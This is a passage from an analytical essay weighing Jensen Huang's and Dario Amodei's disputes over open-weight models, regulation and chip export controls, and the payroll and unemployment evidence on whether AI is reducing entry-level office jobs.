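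Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders never see. Relying on a few of them creates a few points of failure. The signatories say open weights let many researchers look for flaws and give defenders against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers'. They also admit the main risk, that a developer who releases a model's weights loses control of it and can hardly trace or reverse what others do to it.

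Amodei answered three days later in a post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they help competition, but he disagreed that wide access must favour defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable enough model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, and he wanted to use the tests to determine how risky open weights are.

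Amodei's argument is stronger for the most dangerous models. The letter relies heavily on the success of open-source software, where maintainers publish fixes for flaws and most users want to install them. But if somebody finds that an open-weight model can help make a pathogen, the people who most want that ability will keep the old copy. Most of the "many eyes" that Huang hoped for in Paris would examine a model only after its release, when the weights can't be taken back. The signatories have a better case on cybersecurity, since defenders can use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

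Amodei's proposal also has a weakness, which he acknowledges. Testing would have to be global, including in China, or dangerous models would come from places that don't test. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be in danger too. That is plausible, but it is a big assumption for a policy to depend on.

Huang took a different view of regulation in Paris, where, according to Jarich, he wanted governments to regulate AI applications and leave the underlying technology alone. For example, a health regulator would check a diagnostic tool, but nobody would license the model inside it. This works when a regulator can hold a business responsible for each application. It does nothing to stop someone from downloading a model and misusing it at home, which is the danger of open weights that worries Amodei most. Jarich also noticed that the event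 gave little attention to concerns about algorithmic transparency. If Huang shared that attitude, "in the open" had more to do with letting people use the technology than with explaining to regulators how it works.

### The dispute since Paris

Amodei responded on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. He called Huang's description of him, that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry, "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Lichtenberg reported that he also called the pessimists' argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Nvidia accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning that he wanted rules written to suit his own company, but gave no example of Anthropic lobbying against open models.

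The quarrel did not stop the two companies from doing business. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia hardware, so some of Nvidia's money would return to it as chip sales. Huang does not mind when critics say this about his investments in general. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in."

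Huang's remarks about catastrophic risk became blunter in 2026. In May he called talk of an existential threat "ridiculous", as Fortune (2026) reported, and in July he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". At the Goldman Sachs event he said the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch. Companies do sometimes exaggerate a problem to sell the solution, but a sales motive doesn't show whether the problem is real. It also does little to explain why Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. People at other AI companies were concerned too. Days after Huang's open letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a petition on pacing AI development, according to Willison (2026).

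In mid-September, Huang and Amodei appeared separately in the same keynote at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. Amodei argued for slowing down, while Huang said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). That is consistent with his view in Paris only if existing laws already cover every AI application that needs regulating, which he had not claimed in 2025. Huang also told Trump that the president "saw through" the warnings of doom, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

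On 29 September the two men met at a White House lunch, where technology executives agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Huang and others then questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

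By December the argument had moved to export controls, and Huang was in a weaker position. Nvidia said he had resigned on 12 November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. American officials suspect her of spying for China. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the board reinstated him eleven days later and set up a committee on national security and export controls. On 1 December, Huang told Congress that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

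Huang argues that banning chip sales to China would give Huawei a protected market in which to grow. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake American AI without buying more. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) presents both positions. Kimi K3 does not settle the dispute, because Huang can cite it as proof that export controls have failed to hold China back, and Amodei can answer that smuggled chips and distillation got around the controls.

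Events have supported Anthropic's claims about smuggling. In 2025 it cited cases of people carrying chips into China under fake pregnant bellies or alongside live lobsters. Nvidia denied them, although Thubron noted that Chinese customs had documented such cases. In late November 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were found in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, though investigators have not established that anyone diverted them illegally. Jensen Huang had previously said with certainty that his chips were not reaching China this way, but in nearly twelve hours of questioning he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both accused Nvidia's China business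 of endangering national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

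## Who has the evidence on jobs favoured so far?

Overall US job figures have so far been closer to Huang's forecast than to Amodei's. Unemployment is slightly lower than when Amodei gave his warning, and researchers have found no general loss of jobs to AI. But companies have been hiring fewer young people for the office jobs that AI can do, which are the jobs Amodei was worried about. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

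### What each man predicted, and by when

Amodei forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear and unemployment would reach 10–20%. This could have happened as early as May 2026, and the forecast period ends in May 2030. The two figures need separate tests, because half of those jobs could disappear without mass unemployment if people found other work.

Amodei also meant his forecast as a warning that he hoped would make governments prepare. If they did and the jobs survived, he could fairly say the warning had worked. This makes the forecast harder to refute than one with specific numbers would usually be.

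Huang predicted that some jobs would be lost, others changed and new ones created, but he gave no numbers or date, so almost any outcome short of a collapse would fit. His reason is easier to test because it allows no exceptions. Nolan quotes him as saying, "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people."

### When higher productivity creates jobs

When its workers produce more, a company can lower its price and sell more, or it can sell the same amount with fewer workers. Which happens across an industry depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

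Suppose AI lets each worker in an industry produce 50% more, and competition pushes prices down to two-thirds of their old level. Customers then buy 1.5^*e* times as much. Since each worker also produces 1.5 times as much, the industry needs 1.5^(*e* − 1) times as many workers as before.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Change in sales | Workers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 22% | 82 |
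| 1 | up 50% | 100 |
| 2 | up 125% | 150 |

Huang's rule holds for an industry only if the elasticity is above 1. For tax returns it is probably well below that, since people wouldn't file more of them if they were cheaper. For software it could be above 1, because people would use cheap software for many things that aren't worth paying a programmer for today. If companies keep all the savings as profit, customers have no reason to buy more and the industry needs a third fewer workers.

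A single company can still grow while its industry shrinks. For example, an industry might have ten equal companies with 100 workers each and an elasticity of 0.5. One adopts AI first, cuts its prices and raises its market share from 10% to 20%. Once the others have caught up, the industry needs about 816 workers instead of 1,000. The first company employs 163 of them, and the other nine employ 653 instead of 900. An executive at the first company would have seen higher productivity lead to more hiring, as Huang said, while the industry lost 184 jobs.

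*NVIDIA's CEO Says the Jobs Doomsayers Have It Backwards. Here's Why* (South, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Huang asked why anyone wouldn't hire more software engineers if they produced $9 trillion of work for $3 trillion in salaries. This assumes that three times as much software would still sell at the old price. If prices fell to a third, the extra output would bring in no extra money. Huang also cited figures from GitHub, a site where programmers store their code, showing that the number of code changes had tripled since 2023 while the number of developers stayed roughly flat. Code changes are a crude measure of output, but taken at face value, the figures match the middle row of the table and don't show companies hiring more.

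Huang's argument is stronger for the economy as a whole. Customers who save money on one product spend it on others, which creates jobs in industries the formula leaves out. But neither the formula nor Huang's rule accounts for who gets the jobs. If AI does a junior analyst's work and makes a senior analyst more productive, a bank might employ more analysts in total and still stop hiring graduates.

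### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show something like this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could do.

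Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

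Almost all of this came from companies not hiring. Young workers didn't leave exposed jobs any faster than before, although the researchers mention some evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and in posts they avoid filling. Layoff counts are therefore a poor test of Amodei's warning. Employers explicitly blamed AI for only 17,375 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), but that figure doesn't include graduate jobs that were never advertised.

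The evidence points in the direction Amodei predicted, but an 11% fall in three and a half years is far short of half. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in eleven months, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Part of that gap would come from growth in other jobs rather than losses in exposed ones. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up a great deal, which it might if AI keeps improving.

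Most of the young people affected seem to have found other work. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, which is closer to Huang's view. But their new jobs may be worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

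### How much of the gap is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap, but they tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other way. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, at the firms they could follow back to 2018.

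| What the researchers held constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Higher interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test. Education explains about half, and with all three controls the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Graduate jobs may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be hurting graduate jobs because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

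The best sign that AI is involved is that employment trends differ with how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation use its model, Claude, to do tasks for them or to help with them. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. Employment was flat or rising where Claude mostly helps, especially for older workers. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

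Past over-hiring is harder to rule out. Many companies, especially in technology, hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which counts against this explanation. But the study's evidence from the natural check, comparing young workers within the same firm, has become weaker. Earlier versions led with these estimates, which showed a decline of 13% and then 16%. After the researchers improved their data, the estimates still showed a decline but became more sensitive than the raw figures, and the researchers now lead with the simple 19%. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT.

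Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't could also mislead, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the approach is promising. A firm's decision to adopt AI may depend on how well it is already doing, and its gains may come at the expense of firms that don't adopt, as in the example of the ten companies.

Remote work is another proposed explanation. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. According to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*, they attribute 64% of the rise to remote work, because managers find it hard to train beginners from a distance. That leaves about 0.2 percentage points for everything else, including AI. But most of those years came before companies used AI widely, and accounting for working from home shrinks the payroll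 study's gap only from 18 points to 15.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, blames young graduates' difficulty finding work on low hiring in general. Employers are hiring less in every industry and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. The institute points out that the information sector, supposedly one of the most exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This is a good explanation of why graduates are struggling, but a weaker one of why those in occupations exposed to AI are struggling more. Accountants and customer service staff work in every industry, so a comparison of industries can easily miss an effect on occupations.

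### Why the totals have hardly moved

The best-known study to find no effect, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used. Workers' exposure to AI had no visible connection with changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

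This is strong evidence against large job losses across the economy. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, which also found none. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes about 0.6% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national totals. The Yale researchers also didn't isolate AI from other causes. They looked for a disturbance large enough to need explaining and haven't found one.

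A Danish study of 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms, summarised by Digital Applied (2026), found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours. It covers 2023 and 2024, before AI could do much office work unsupervised. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment but 6.7% lower growth in real wages where people used AI most. They attribute the slower growth to AI, but the effect was largest among the lowest-paid workers and absent among the highest-paid, which is odd for a technology that mostly does office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in base pay.

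A test designed for 2026 went against Amodei. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) reasoned that this might be the first year in which workplaces used enough AI to affect graduate unemployment, and that summer was the time to look. They found no jump in June, July and August in the government's monthly household survey. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

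The household survey samples few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a shop also counts as employed. But the loss of half of entry-level office jobs would be hard to miss, and nothing like it had begun by that summer.

The official figures can't separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes, but they can be used to test Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. The rate was 4.2% when he made the forecast. In November 2026 it was 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). To reach even 10%, another six in every hundred workers would have to lose their jobs and not find new ones.

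The low unemployment rate makes the job market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force also shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over the previous three months, which he said is enough to keep unemployment from rising because there is almost no net immigration. Companies are not hiring as Huang's rule would suggest, though higher interest rates and inflation may be holding them back.

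Recent graduates are doing worse than the average worker, but their position has improved. The New York Fed, which counts graduates aged 22 to 27, put their unemployment rate at about 5.7% at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), while 42.5% of those in work had jobs that don't usually require a degree. AI can't have started the problem, because recent graduates lost their advantage over other workers in early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT (Olson, 2026, *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*).

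There is less evidence on the new jobs Huang promised. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI. That supports Huang, but 3% is fewer than 40 people, and people who were never hired can't report losing a job.

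### What they said in 2026

Neither man has changed his forecast much. In June 2026 Amodei repeated both numbers, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He spoke of economic growth of 5–10% a year, compared with the 10% he had imagined in 2025. His tone was a little softer, as he said that "no doom is coming" but that he was "still of the same order of concern". The article doesn't mention a new deadline. If each repetition restarted the five years, the forecast could never fail, so the fair date for judging it is still May 2030.

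Huang's tone has hardened since Paris, where he accepted that some jobs would become obsolete. In March 2026 he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". By June he was calling the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accusing the chief executives who make such claims of having a "God complex". Amodei never claimed that half of all jobs would disappear. Huang still holds that AI automates tasks rather than whole professions, and that people such as nurses and radiologists will move on to supervision and judgement.

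He also said that the pessimists confuse jobs with tasks. Amodei replied that he had spent five pages of an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the difference. The distinction doesn't settle the matter, because a company may not need a junior employee if AI takes over most of the work, even if the profession survives.

Nvidia and Anthropic both gain from what their chief executives say. Nvidia's revenue reached $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, up 85% in a year. People who feared for their jobs might press governments to tax or restrict the AI that runs on its chips. Amodei's forecast also promotes Anthropic's products to employers, since it implies that those products can do much of their office work. He denies that this is marketing, and the tax he proposed would cost his company money. These interests don't make either man's claims false, but they are a reason to check both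 against outside data. Anthropic has also published evidence that doesn't support Amodei's forecast. In March 2026, two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, reported no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, according to Digital Applied.
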